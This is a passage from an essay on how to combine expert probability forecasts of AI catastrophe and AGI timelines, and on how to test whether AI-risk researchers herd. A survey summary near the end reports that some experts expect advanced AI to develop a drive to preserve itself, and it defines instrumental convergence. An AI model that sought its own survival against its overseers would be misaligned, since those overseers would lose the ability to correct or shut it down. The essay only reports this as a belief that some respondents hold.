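Trimming is a compromise between the mean and the median, but the organiser has to decide how much to trim. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that there is no principled way to choose the amount from a single set of forecasts. An organiser could therefore try several levels and publish the result she likes. Trimming also removes unusual forecasts, including any from someone who knows something the others don't.

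If one expert answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds gives a pooled figure of 0% whatever the other four say, unless one of them says 100%, which leaves the result undefined. Researchers usually replace such answers with something less extreme. Satopää and his co-authors, who averaged on a similar scale, changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. This is harmless when most forecasts lie between 5% and 95%, but on this panel the result depends heavily on the replacement value. Replacing 0% with 1% gives a pooled figure of 6.3%, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 1.0%. It would be better to ask the expert whether she thinks the catastrophe is impossible or just too unlikely to be worth estimating.

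### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The mean is exactly right if one of the five experts has judged the evidence correctly, the other four have nothing to add, and you can't tell which one is correct. There is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50%, a one-in-five chance that it is 20%, and so on, which makes 15.2% overall. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, uses this argument and adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not on log-odds. Suppose a $12 billion precaution would prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the risk is 15.2%, but not if it is 4.0%. The one-in-five chance that the most worried expert is right accounts for $10 billion of the expected loss.

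The essay also shows that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third, as it does with the mean. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The organiser can scale the figures up to 100%, but the pooled probability of an outcome would then depend on whether the survey also asked about the others.

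The geometric mean of odds, however, works better when new evidence arrives. Suppose all five experts agree that a new test result is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Tripling the pooled odds gives 11.2%, and so does tripling each expert's odds and then pooling. With the mean of the probabilities, the order matters, because pooling first gives 35.0% and updating each expert first gives 26.9%. Someone who prefers the mean can reply that the result should also change how far we trust each expert, since those more worried about a catastrophe thought the result more likely. Reweighting the experts accordingly gives 35.0% in either order.

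The choice also depends on how one measures mistakes. If the penalty is the square of the error, averaging probabilities gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed improvement. The squared penalty is almost the same for forecasts of 0.01% and 1%, but if the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is about twice as large for 0.01% as for 1%. People who think the difference between 0.01% and 1% matters therefore have a reason to use the geometric mean of odds.

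Much of the dispute is about how to interpret an extreme answer. One of the essay's readers imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good bet, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another reader replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the Covid virus contains it, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

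The answer nearest to 0% or 100% is not always the one with the most evidence behind it. Anyone who assumes a coin is fair will give a particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million, whereas someone who gives it 10% is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Similarly, the expert on the AI panel who says 0.1% may have found strong evidence of safety, or she may just be starting from the rarity of catastrophes.

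### The record on short-run questions

The mean has usually done worse than other ways of combining forecasts of world events. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that a formula based on log-odds beat several common rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Readers of the online essay reported that the median and the average of log-odds had also beaten the mean on Metaculus.

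The 2022 study shows why, using several years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For forecasters who had no training and worked alone, averaging their probabilities a month before the outcome cancelled random errors, which improved the score by 0.07. But it also pulled the forecasts towards 50% and lost some information, which made the score worse by 0.02. Averaging on a scale much like log-odds avoided most of this loss. Trimming also removed most of the pull towards 50% for these forecasters, but made almost no difference for superforecasters.

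The differences between rules are often small. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared many methods on three datasets. Most beat the plain mean and the median, but their accuracy was very similar. Pooling of any kind may also help less than people expect. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined nearly 10,000 sets of professional economic forecasts and found that the mean beat most individual forecasters less than 70% of the time. They counted how often the mean did better, not by how much, so the average gain could still be worthwhile. But an organiser can't assume that a pooled figure is better than any given expert's.

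This evidence can't settle whether 15.2% or 4.0% is the better summary of the AI panel. It would take dozens of similar questions to tell from outcomes whether forecasts of 4% or 15% are closer to the truth, and hundreds to tell 4% from 1%. Whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2100 is a single question, and the questions in these studies resolved within months.

### Extremising

Suppose five people each have a different piece of evidence about an event that was equally likely to happen or not, and each says 60%. Every rule so far gives 60%. But each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, and if the five pieces are independent, the odds should be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is 88%. Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50% to allow for evidence that is spread among the experts in this way. The usual method is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor a, which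 is the same as applying this formula to the pooled probability p:

extremised probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a factor of 1.5, the AI panel's 4.0% becomes about 0.9%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons to move a combined forecast away from 50%. The first applies only to the mean. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a careless forecaster can overshoot by at most 10 points but undershoot by as much as 90, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The second applies to the median and the average log-odds as well. A sensible forecaster who knows she has seen only part of the evidence keeps her answer nearer to 50%. She may be right to do so, but the group has more evidence, so its pooled forecast should be more confident than hers.

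They tested this on 80 questions about world events from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. These were the factors that gave the best Brier scores:

| Group and rule | Best factor | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

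In line with the theory, experts needed smaller factors than non-experts, presumably because they thought they were missing less, and medians needed smaller factors than means. But the researchers chose the factors after seeing the outcomes. They also left out a question they considered misleading. The mean forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, so extremising would have made it worse. They describe the figures as illustrative, and say that in later work they sometimes found the best factor to be below 1, presumably because those forecasters were already too extreme.

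Extremising away from 50% makes sense only if 50% was a reasonable starting point. Strictly speaking, as *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes, the adjustment should move the average away from the prior, which is the probability people would have given before seeing any particular evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much this matters. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, the combined evidence justifies 10%. If they start at 10% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, the combined evidence justifies 50%.

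The same arithmetic gives very different results for the AI panel, depending on the prior and on how independent the experts' evidence is:

| Prior | Factor 1 (fully shared evidence) | Factor 1.5 | Factor 5 (fully independent evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 1 in 7.5 million |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 7.9% | 93% |

So the same five answers could justify near-certainty of either safety or catastrophe. Neither figure is credible, since experts on AI risk don't have fully independent evidence. But the table shows that extremising needs a prior, and the two sides in the 2023 debate disagreed about the prior. An organiser who uses the standard formula without considering the prior has in effect chosen 50%, which lowers any estimate already below 50%.

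The right factor depends on how much evidence the experts share. If one expert says 4% and four others copy her, the pooled estimate is still 4%, but a factor of 1.5 lowers it to about 0.8% without any new evidence. In a simple model where every expert sees a normally distributed signal, the right factor is the effective number of judgements. For five experts, that is 1.5 if the errors in their signals have a correlation of about 0.58, and nearly 2.8 if the correlation is 0.2.

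In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for a factor that would be reasonably safe without this knowledge. They considered forecasts of a quantity, such as economic growth. If growth is normally 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, the average is 1.3%, and a factor of 1.5 would move it further from 3%, to 0.5%. They assumed roughly that each extra expert adds less than the one before, and compared each rule with somebody who knows everything the experts know. With five experts, averaging achieves at least 34% of that person's improvement on the prior. Extremising by a suitable factor, which approaches 1.73 for large panels, raises this minimum to 41%. But they proved that no fixed factor works well both when the experts' evidence is identical and when it is independent.

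The Good Judgment Project's data show the same thing in practice. Satopää and colleagues tested a more elaborate formula that estimates how much of a crowd's disagreement comes from different information and extremises accordingly. It was the most accurate overall of the statistical rules they compared that need no record of past performance. But when nearly all the forecasters belonged to one team and had discussed the questions together, it did worse than a simple average on the transformed scale, because it treated some of their random disagreement as evidence of different information.

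Forecasters of AI catastrophe are more like a team than a group of strangers. They read the same papers and know one another's estimates, and few of them can have private information about 2100. Without evidence that they hold different information, the safest extremizing factor is 1, which leaves the combined probability unchanged.

### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights waste information if some experts are known to be better than others. In Cooke's classical model, the standard method in engineering and risk analysis, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one that has a 95% chance of being too high. The organisers then work out how likely results at least as bad as hers would be if her stated probabilities were right.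 If only four of ten true values fall inside her 90% ranges, for example, the chance is about 1 in 7,000. They multiply this score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so that she can't do well by making them enormous, and weight her answers by the product. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, reviewed 33 studies that had used the Classical Model. They set the experts' weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence, although Cooke invented the method, and the check covered only the test questions, not the questions the studies were meant to answer.

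Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed measuring how much each person improves the group's forecast. Suppose three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, and the event happens. The mean is 53%, with a squared error of 0.22. Removing the person who said 20% would have raised the mean to 70% and reduced the error to 0.09, so she made the forecast worse. Removing the person who said 80% would have increased the error to 0.36, so he made the forecast better. Budescu and Chen average each person's contributions over many questions, drop everyone whose average is negative and weight the rest by their averages. In a study of 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, this method did better than equal weights and better than weights based on individual accuracy. It also helps guard against herding, because someone who always repeats the group's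 average contributes nothing, however accurate she is, since the average would be the same without her.

Both methods need known outcomes, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes. One of the formulas that Satopää and colleagues tested gives a newcomer the accuracy score of someone who always answers 50%. Everyone on a panel about AI extinction would be a newcomer, so their accuracy weights would all be equal.

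Organisers could use short-run questions about AI as test questions instead. But in the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so weights based on those results would barely favour either group. A larger set of questions might show more clearly which individuals are more accurate, though someone who predicts benchmark scores well may not be good at predicting how governments would handle a dangerous system. Performance weights are therefore most useful for the near-term steps of a longer argument, where the test questions resemble the real ones.

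### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to identify people with better information without knowing any outcomes. They ask each person for an answer and for a guess at how many other people will give it. Suppose they ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people say yes. Those who say yes expect nearly everybody to agree, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to get it wrong. If the average guess is that 75% will say yes, then people predicted that 25% would say no, but 35% did. The method selects "no" because it is more popular than predicted, and so gets the right answer even though most people got it wrong.

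The researchers tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, and artwork prices, and on dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

The method works because some people know the answer and why others will miss it. In the AI debate, sceptics can predict that AI-safety researchers will give high probabilities, and AI-safety researchers can predict that superforecasters will give low ones, but this shows only that they have followed the argument. The method also chooses between answers such as yes and no, whereas the disagreement here is between probabilities like 1% and 20%. It may be more useful for factual questions within the debate, such as whether a published safety technique has failed when other laboratories tried it.

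### Weighting clusters of similar experts

When there is no track record to use, an organiser can at least stop one group from dominating because of its size by averaging within each group first and then across groups. Suppose nine experts who trained together say 20%, and three from elsewhere say 1%. The mean of all twelve estimates is 15.25%, while averaging by group first gives 10.5%. If the organiser uses the geometric mean of odds instead, grouping lowers the result from 10.1% to 4.8%.

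Counting nine people as one discounts their judgements too much unless they have all copied a single source. It is better to weight each cluster by its effective number of judgements. If the errors within each cluster have a correlation of 0.6, the nine count as about 1.55 judgements and the three as about 1.36, which gives a pooled figure of 11.1%. With a correlation of 0.3, the pooled figure is 12.1%. These calculations assume that the two clusters are independent, which is optimistic if everyone has read the same papers.

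The result also depends on how the organiser groups the experts. If she splits the three sceptics into two clusters because one of them is an economist, the figure falls to 7.3%. If she instead splits the nine worried experts into three clusters by employer, it goes back up to 15.25%. Both divisions sound reasonable, so an organiser who has seen the answers could choose the one that gives the number she wants.

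The organiser should therefore define the clusters before she sees any estimates, preferably with help from someone who has no stake in the result. Useful signs of dependence include a shared supervisor, employer or funder, reliance on the same forecasting model, and the names people give when asked whom they defer to. Similar answers alone are not a reliable sign of dependence. If ten people reach 20% independently, their agreement is strong evidence, and putting them in one cluster because they agree would discard that evidence. If several ways of drawing the clusters are defensible, she can calculate the combined figure for each and publish them all.

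### Combining dates

AI timelines are probability distributions over years, and there are two natural ways to average them. Suppose Ann's and Bob's forecasts for human-level AI are normal curves, with Ann's centred on 2030 and Bob's on 2060. The organiser can average probabilities by taking each year and averaging the chances that Ann and Bob give to AI arriving by then. Or she can average quantiles by taking each level of probability and averaging the years by which Ann's and Bob's forecasts reach it.

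| Chance that AI has arrived | Ann | Bob | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2050 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2060 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2032 | 2070 | 2067 | 2051 |

Averaging quantiles gives an 80% chance that AI will arrive between 2039 and 2051. Ann thinks this is practically impossible, and Bob gives it only about a 12% chance. Averaging probabilities gives those years a 6% chance and produces two peaks, one around 2030 and another around 2060. This describes the situation much better if either Ann or Bob is roughly right and we don't know which.

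Averaging quantiles makes more sense when experts have the same picture of events and their dates differ only because of random errors. If ten people with similar models give central dates from 2038 to 2046, a combined distribution as narrow as their individual ones may well be right, and averaging probabilities would make it too wide. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two methods always give the same mean date (2045 for Ann and Bob) but that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution. Averaging quantiles also performed better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, but economists forecasting next year's growth rarely disagree as much as people forecasting the arrival of human-level AI.

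Quantiles are also hard to average when someone thinks AI may never reach the stated level. If Bob gave "never" a 20% chance, there would be no year by which he is 90% confident AI will have reached it, and so nothing to average with Ann's 2032. Averaging probabilities instead gives "never" a 10% chance. AI Impacts averaged its respondents' curves this way.

Even so, a small change in the weights can move the median date by many years. In the example, the averaged probability is just under 50% in 2034 and 51% in 2045, because little probability falls between the two peaks. If Bob gets 52% of the weight instead of 50%, the median moves from 2035 to 2046. A newspaper could then report that the experts had pushed back their forecasts by 11 years, even though neither had changed their forecast.

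### When to give no single number

A single number is misleading when hardly anybody holds an opinion close to it. At the end of the 2023 debate, the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Averaging the probabilities gives a midpoint of 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. Neither midpoint describes what either camp believes, and the two differ only because of the formula used.

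Pooling answers is pointless if the experts had different definitions of a catastrophe in mind. The organiser has to set one definition and ask again. Averaging two people's rankings of harms can also produce an order of priorities that neither would accept.

Some decisions require a single number, as when a government compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss. The government can then try each defensible rule and see whether the decision changes. A precaution that is worth buying at a risk of 0.5% is worth buying under every rule for the five-person panel, including extremising, which gives 0.9%. If it is worth buying only above 10%, the decision depends on whether the government averages probabilities or log-odds, and officials should say so and defend their choice.

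## Testing whether AI-risk researchers are herding

One online essay describes people's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work) as suspiciously correlated. It suggests, as a guess, that the views spread more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning. A reader replied that this seemed difficult to disprove and asked what exactly the claim was. The question was fair, because people who read the same test results ought to have correlated views, so the correlation alone is no evidence of copying.

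Researchers can't test forecasts of AI catastrophe for herding in the ways that work for stock analysts and pollsters. They can still look for observations that should come out differently depending on whether people mostly share evidence or mostly copy one another:

| Observation | If people mostly share evidence | If people mostly copy or feel pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public answers | Nearly the same | Public answers lie closer to what colleagues seem to think |
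| A famous person states a view without new data | Few people move | Many people move towards it |
| Spread of answers over time | Narrows as forecasts become more accurate | Narrows without any gain in accuracy |
| Errors on questions that have resolved | Alike for everyone who saw the same evidence | Most alike among people who know or follow one another |
| Whom people rely on | Many different sources | A few individuals |

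### Private answers and public ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, polled readers of one of his posts for both their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views. The impressions put powerful AI notably earlier. At the time, Cotra's report gave a median date of 2050 or 2055, and surveys of machine-learning researchers gave even later dates. Kokotajlo concluded that information cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were so long, at least in his own community. He also thought that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet or were vague about their reasons, partly because they feared spreading dangerous ideas and partly because the public finds early dates crazier than late ones.

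He rightly called this weak evidence, because the respondents chose to answer and had come to read a post by someone who expected AI early. Still, the gap between their two answers suggests that they deferred, and that deferring made their dates later. But deference produces a cascade only if the people being deferred to are also repeating somebody, and Cotra had built her own forecasting model. The person Kokotajlo was arguing with had the opposite worry. If people treated a date within 20 years as the reasonable default and nobody published a solid defence of it, newcomers might adopt that date because everyone else seemed to.

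Employers can also create a gap between private and public opinion. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A former employee also described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Published work from such a company would be more reassuring than its researchers' private views.

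There is some evidence of a gap between researchers' private and public views, but nobody has measured its size. A researcher could measure it by randomly splitting a group in half, asking one half for anonymous forecasts and telling the other half that their forecasts will appear with their names. If the named forecasts were closer together, pressure to conform would be the likely reason, since both halves would have the same evidence on average.

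### Who relies on whom

In October 2022, Clarke asked 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI-safety researchers, to name the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, meaning that they relied on their own impressions. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came next, well ahead of the rest. Giving extra points for first choices changed the order only slightly.

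Clarke and his co-author put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano into one cluster because the views of all three depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three may therefore have had little more than one independent source.

An invented example gives an idea of what such a pattern costs. Suppose that, of 90 people, 30 make independent estimates, 30 repeat Cotra's, and the other 30 divide equally between three other experts. If all the original estimates are independent and equally reliable, the effective number of judgements is:

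1 / (30 × (1/90)² + (1/3)² + 3 × (1/9)²) = 6.6

Most of the loss comes from the people who repeat Cotra. Without them, the remaining 60 would count as about 10.9 judgements.

This calculation can't be done with the real survey, which asked for names but not for how much weight each one carried. Clarke listed other limitations, including that anyone could take part and that there is no clear line between examining an argument for oneself and deferring to its author. He was surprised by how many people claimed to rely on their own view, and suspected that some did so because it sounds impressive. He also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often. One respondent later admitted to having been too eager to claim an independent view that was really a mixture of confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from people nearby. The same person felt strongly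 influenced by dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo, despite doubts about how they reached them.

These are all reasons to think that the survey understated deference. But it covered users of two websites, not AI-risk researchers in general, and asked about dates, not the chance of catastrophe. It is also four years old. Ajeya Cotra was the most popular source, and anyone still using the date she gave in 2022 may be deferring to an opinion she no longer holds. According to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, she revised a set of predictions in early 2026, a month after making them, because she had underestimated how fast AI agents would improve at writing software.

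### Movement without new data

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a post about "death with dignity", in which he treated humanity's destruction by AI as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out that the post caused a big reaction although it contained no substantial new arguments. He couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if somebody else had written it, and he thought this was evidence that people were responding to Yudkowsky's beliefs and not just his reasoning. He also argued that Yudkowsky's old writings contained a series of dramatic, overconfident predictions about technology, and that his estimate of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

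This is close to the test in the table, but a strong reaction doesn't show that readers changed their beliefs. They may have been upset or angry, or argued about the post, without altering their own estimates. Nobody asked a sample of them for a probability before and after they read it.

Garfinkel's critics mostly attacked his use of the track record. He had described his examples as cherry-picked, and he later agreed that he should have explained how he found them. One alignment researcher replied that pioneers will always have mixed records, while people who never make bold claims have no mistakes to find. He added that people should defer to pioneers mainly about which ideas to take seriously, and less about exact probabilities. This distinction is sensible, but in drawing it he conceded much of what Garfinkel wanted, since Garfinkel was writing about probabilities. The researcher also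 counted it in Yudkowsky's favour that the community had gradually moved towards his position over a decade. But this assumes that people moved because of the arguments, which is what is in dispute.

Opinion has also moved the other way. Around 2020, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier many people around him had thought AI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. They had since become less pessimistic, though he found little new evidence to justify the change. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have been made a decade earlier. He blamed too much deference and a tendency to underestimate how uncertain and optimistic the field's prominent figures were.

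A colleague remembered those years differently. Nearly everybody he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 still held it, and he thought the average had changed because newcomers with other opinions had joined. A group's average can move a long way without anyone changing their mind, so a survey needs to follow the same individuals to tell whether people changed their views or the group's membership changed. But he did recall some bizarre cases of deference in 2016 and 2017. For a while, people were worried because "people at OpenAI" had short timelines, although it was unclear who at OpenAI had them or how short they were.

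Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, report on a 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI. They found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. They suggest two explanations. People may defer to their social or intellectual peers (normative influence), or they may infer that if people they trust have changed their minds, some surprising evidence must have come to light (informational influence). The researchers think the second is more likely but say their project can't separate the two.

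This test would be fairly easy to run. Participants could forecast what they would believe if their peers became more worried, then forecast again, assuming they had read all their peers' reasons and found nothing new. Someone who treats other people's changes of mind as a sign of evidence they haven't seen should forecast almost no change in their own belief in the second case.

Even when researchers adjust to their colleagues' forecasts for innocent reasons, the group can overreact if everyone has already seen the evidence. Suppose a new report justifies raising each person's forecast by 2 percentage points. If everyone also adds half of the average change they see among colleagues, the group ends up 4 points higher, because 2 plus half of 4 is 4. If they add 80% of that change, the group moves by 10 points. In general, the final change is the justified change divided by (1 − w), where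 w is the weight on colleagues' average change. The forecasts still move in the right direction after real news, so checking only the direction would not reveal the herding.

### Insularity and fashion

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 people in the field and asked what mistakes it had made. Eight said it was too insular, for instance because it ignores academics in other disciplines or uses off-putting jargon. Four said people don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, believed there were "probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Another objected to the hero worship of a few leaders, including Yudkowsky and Christiano.

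The interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024. McLean chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and warns that they don't represent the whole field. Since he didn't raise every topic with everyone, the other 13 didn't necessarily think their colleagues were independent. Several interviewees criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from it was available to interview.

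Transformer's article describes conditions in which researchers could easily copy one another. Researchers and funders in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work in the same buildings, share houses and date one another, and many publish on LessWrong before or instead of peer review. Much of the money comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million on preparing for transformative AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so its account is unlikely to be hostile.

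One alleged fashion is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand AI systems by studying their internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In McLean's interviews, Daniel Filan suspected a similar habit in forecasting. Many people expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble the Go-playing program AlphaGo when that was the exciting breakthrough, and now expect it to resemble a language model.

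None of this is direct evidence of herding. People may crowd into a subject because it has started to produce results, and they may reasonably expect future systems to resemble the best current ones. Friendship is weak evidence too, since research on groupthink gives little support to the idea that close groups make worse decisions. The essayist who thought views on AGI were suspiciously correlated still wanted more small, insular intellectual circles, each with its own assumptions, because their members can develop an unusual idea without having to justify its foundations to every outsider. This helps if the circles start from different assumptions, but anyone combining their members' forecasts would still need to count each circle as a cluster.

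A separate criticism is that early dates get more attention than later ones. In an online discussion after *AI 2027* appeared, one participant said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Another was surprised, because almost everyone he heard was worried about the next few years. Two of the most widely promoted forecasts, *AI 2027* and the essay series *Situational Awareness*, gave early dates, and *AI 2027* had an animated website and inspired a YouTube video. Some people defended the emphasis on early dates, arguing that governments need to act soonest if AI arrives soonest. Another replied that the attention early dates get just for being startling is unlikely to match the attention they deserve.

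Kokotajlo said in the discussion that he had believed the timeline in *AI 2027*. By then his median was the end of 2028, about a year later than before. So at least one forecaster with a startling timeline wasn't exaggerating. But even if all of a field's members are honest and independent, the field can look unanimous when the public hears mostly from one end of the range of forecasts.

### How much people disagree, and how much they think they do

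People can't drift towards a consensus unless they have some idea of what it is, and AI researchers haven't always had an accurate one. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, found that respondents to the first AI Impacts survey varied widely in their forecasts of when machines would outdo humans at every task. Those who had studied in Asia, for example, expected it in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74 years. Yet more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

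Some of them were probably right, since half of any group is closer to the middle than the other half. But people who think everyone already agrees with them feel no pressure to change their answers, so this result counts somewhat against herding across the whole profession. People may still have copied their immediate colleagues and mistaken those colleagues' views for the profession's. Such copying would also help explain the gap between Asia and North America, though so would differences in education or culture.

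In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or postgraduate training in machine learning. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

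People can arrive at clusters of beliefs like these without copying each other. Anyone who thinks that AI will have no goals has a good reason to think that people can turn it off, so the two beliefs would go together even if respondents had never influenced each other. It would be more suspicious if people in the same social group agreed about things that have no logical connection. Field's results contain a hint of this, involving two views that someone could easily hold separately. On a five-point scale of agreement, AI-safety researchers averaged 4.29 for the claim that some AIs may have welfare that matters morally, compared with 3.29 for academics. They also agreed much less than academics did with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks (1.57 against 3.27).

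This evidence is weak. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will seek many of the same things, such as their own survival. The link between familiarity and concern fits the view that the two sides disagree because they have read different arguments. But people who are already worried may read more about the subject, and extensive reading barely changed the sceptics' minds in the 2023 debate.

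The strongest evidence against herding across the whole field is how large and long-lasting its disagreements are. The two sides in that debate were still far apart at the end. Even McLean's interviewees, who all took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, disagreed about what the first human-level AI would be like. Seven thought it would be much like today's language models, and four thought it would be quite different. McLean concluded that the field was more split than an outsider might infer.

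The range of published dates is just as wide. Two of the three recent forecasts that Lee (2026) compares in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the prediction of AGI in 2027 be scored?") are 23 years apart. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027, while the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey said 2050. Definitions account for some of the gap, because the institute asked about AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person, whereas Benaich gave no definition. The institute's experts also answered five months before Benaich's report.

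However, researchers cannot tell from disagreement between camps whether people within a camp are copying one another. To find out whether each camp's answers are converging without becoming more accurate, they would have to ask the same people the same question every year and publish the spread of answers within each camp. Few surveys on AI risk do this.

### Shared errors

Some questions about AI have now resolved, or their predicted dates have passed. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters both expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than one did. The Metaculus crowd predicted a different milestone too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes a community forecast of January 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI system, about 25 years earlier than the crowd had predicted in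 early 2020. The question was still open in October 2026.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group estimated AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected. By November, the group had found that AI was progressing faster than even its most aggressive forecast from August.

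If the whole field were following one leader, its mistakes would probably be in the same direction, and these aren't. But the questions were different, and a group's average error can't show who copied whom. A better test would compare pairs of forecasters. Suppose the errors of two strangers who read the same reports have a correlation of 0.3, while those of two colleagues have a correlation of 0.5. Shared evidence could explain the 0.3, and the rest would have to come from contact between colleagues, evidence that only they share, or a tendency for similar people to work together. The Forecasting Research Institute already has 38 resolved questions from its tournament, so it could try a rough version of this test if it also knew who worked with whom.

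### The shifts in timelines during 2026

Forecasters who move in opposite directions are unlikely to be copying each other, and in the first half of 2026 this seemed to be happening. The AI Futures authors had responded to their February assessment by putting AGI between 2029 and 2032, but in April they moved their dates earlier again. Lee's comparison gives Kokotajlo's April date for AI that can take over coding at an AI company as 2028. On Metaculus, meanwhile, the date for weakly general AI had moved later. These are the crowd's forecasts, from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in February 2025 and from later copies of its question list in June and October 2026:

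| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the crowd's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

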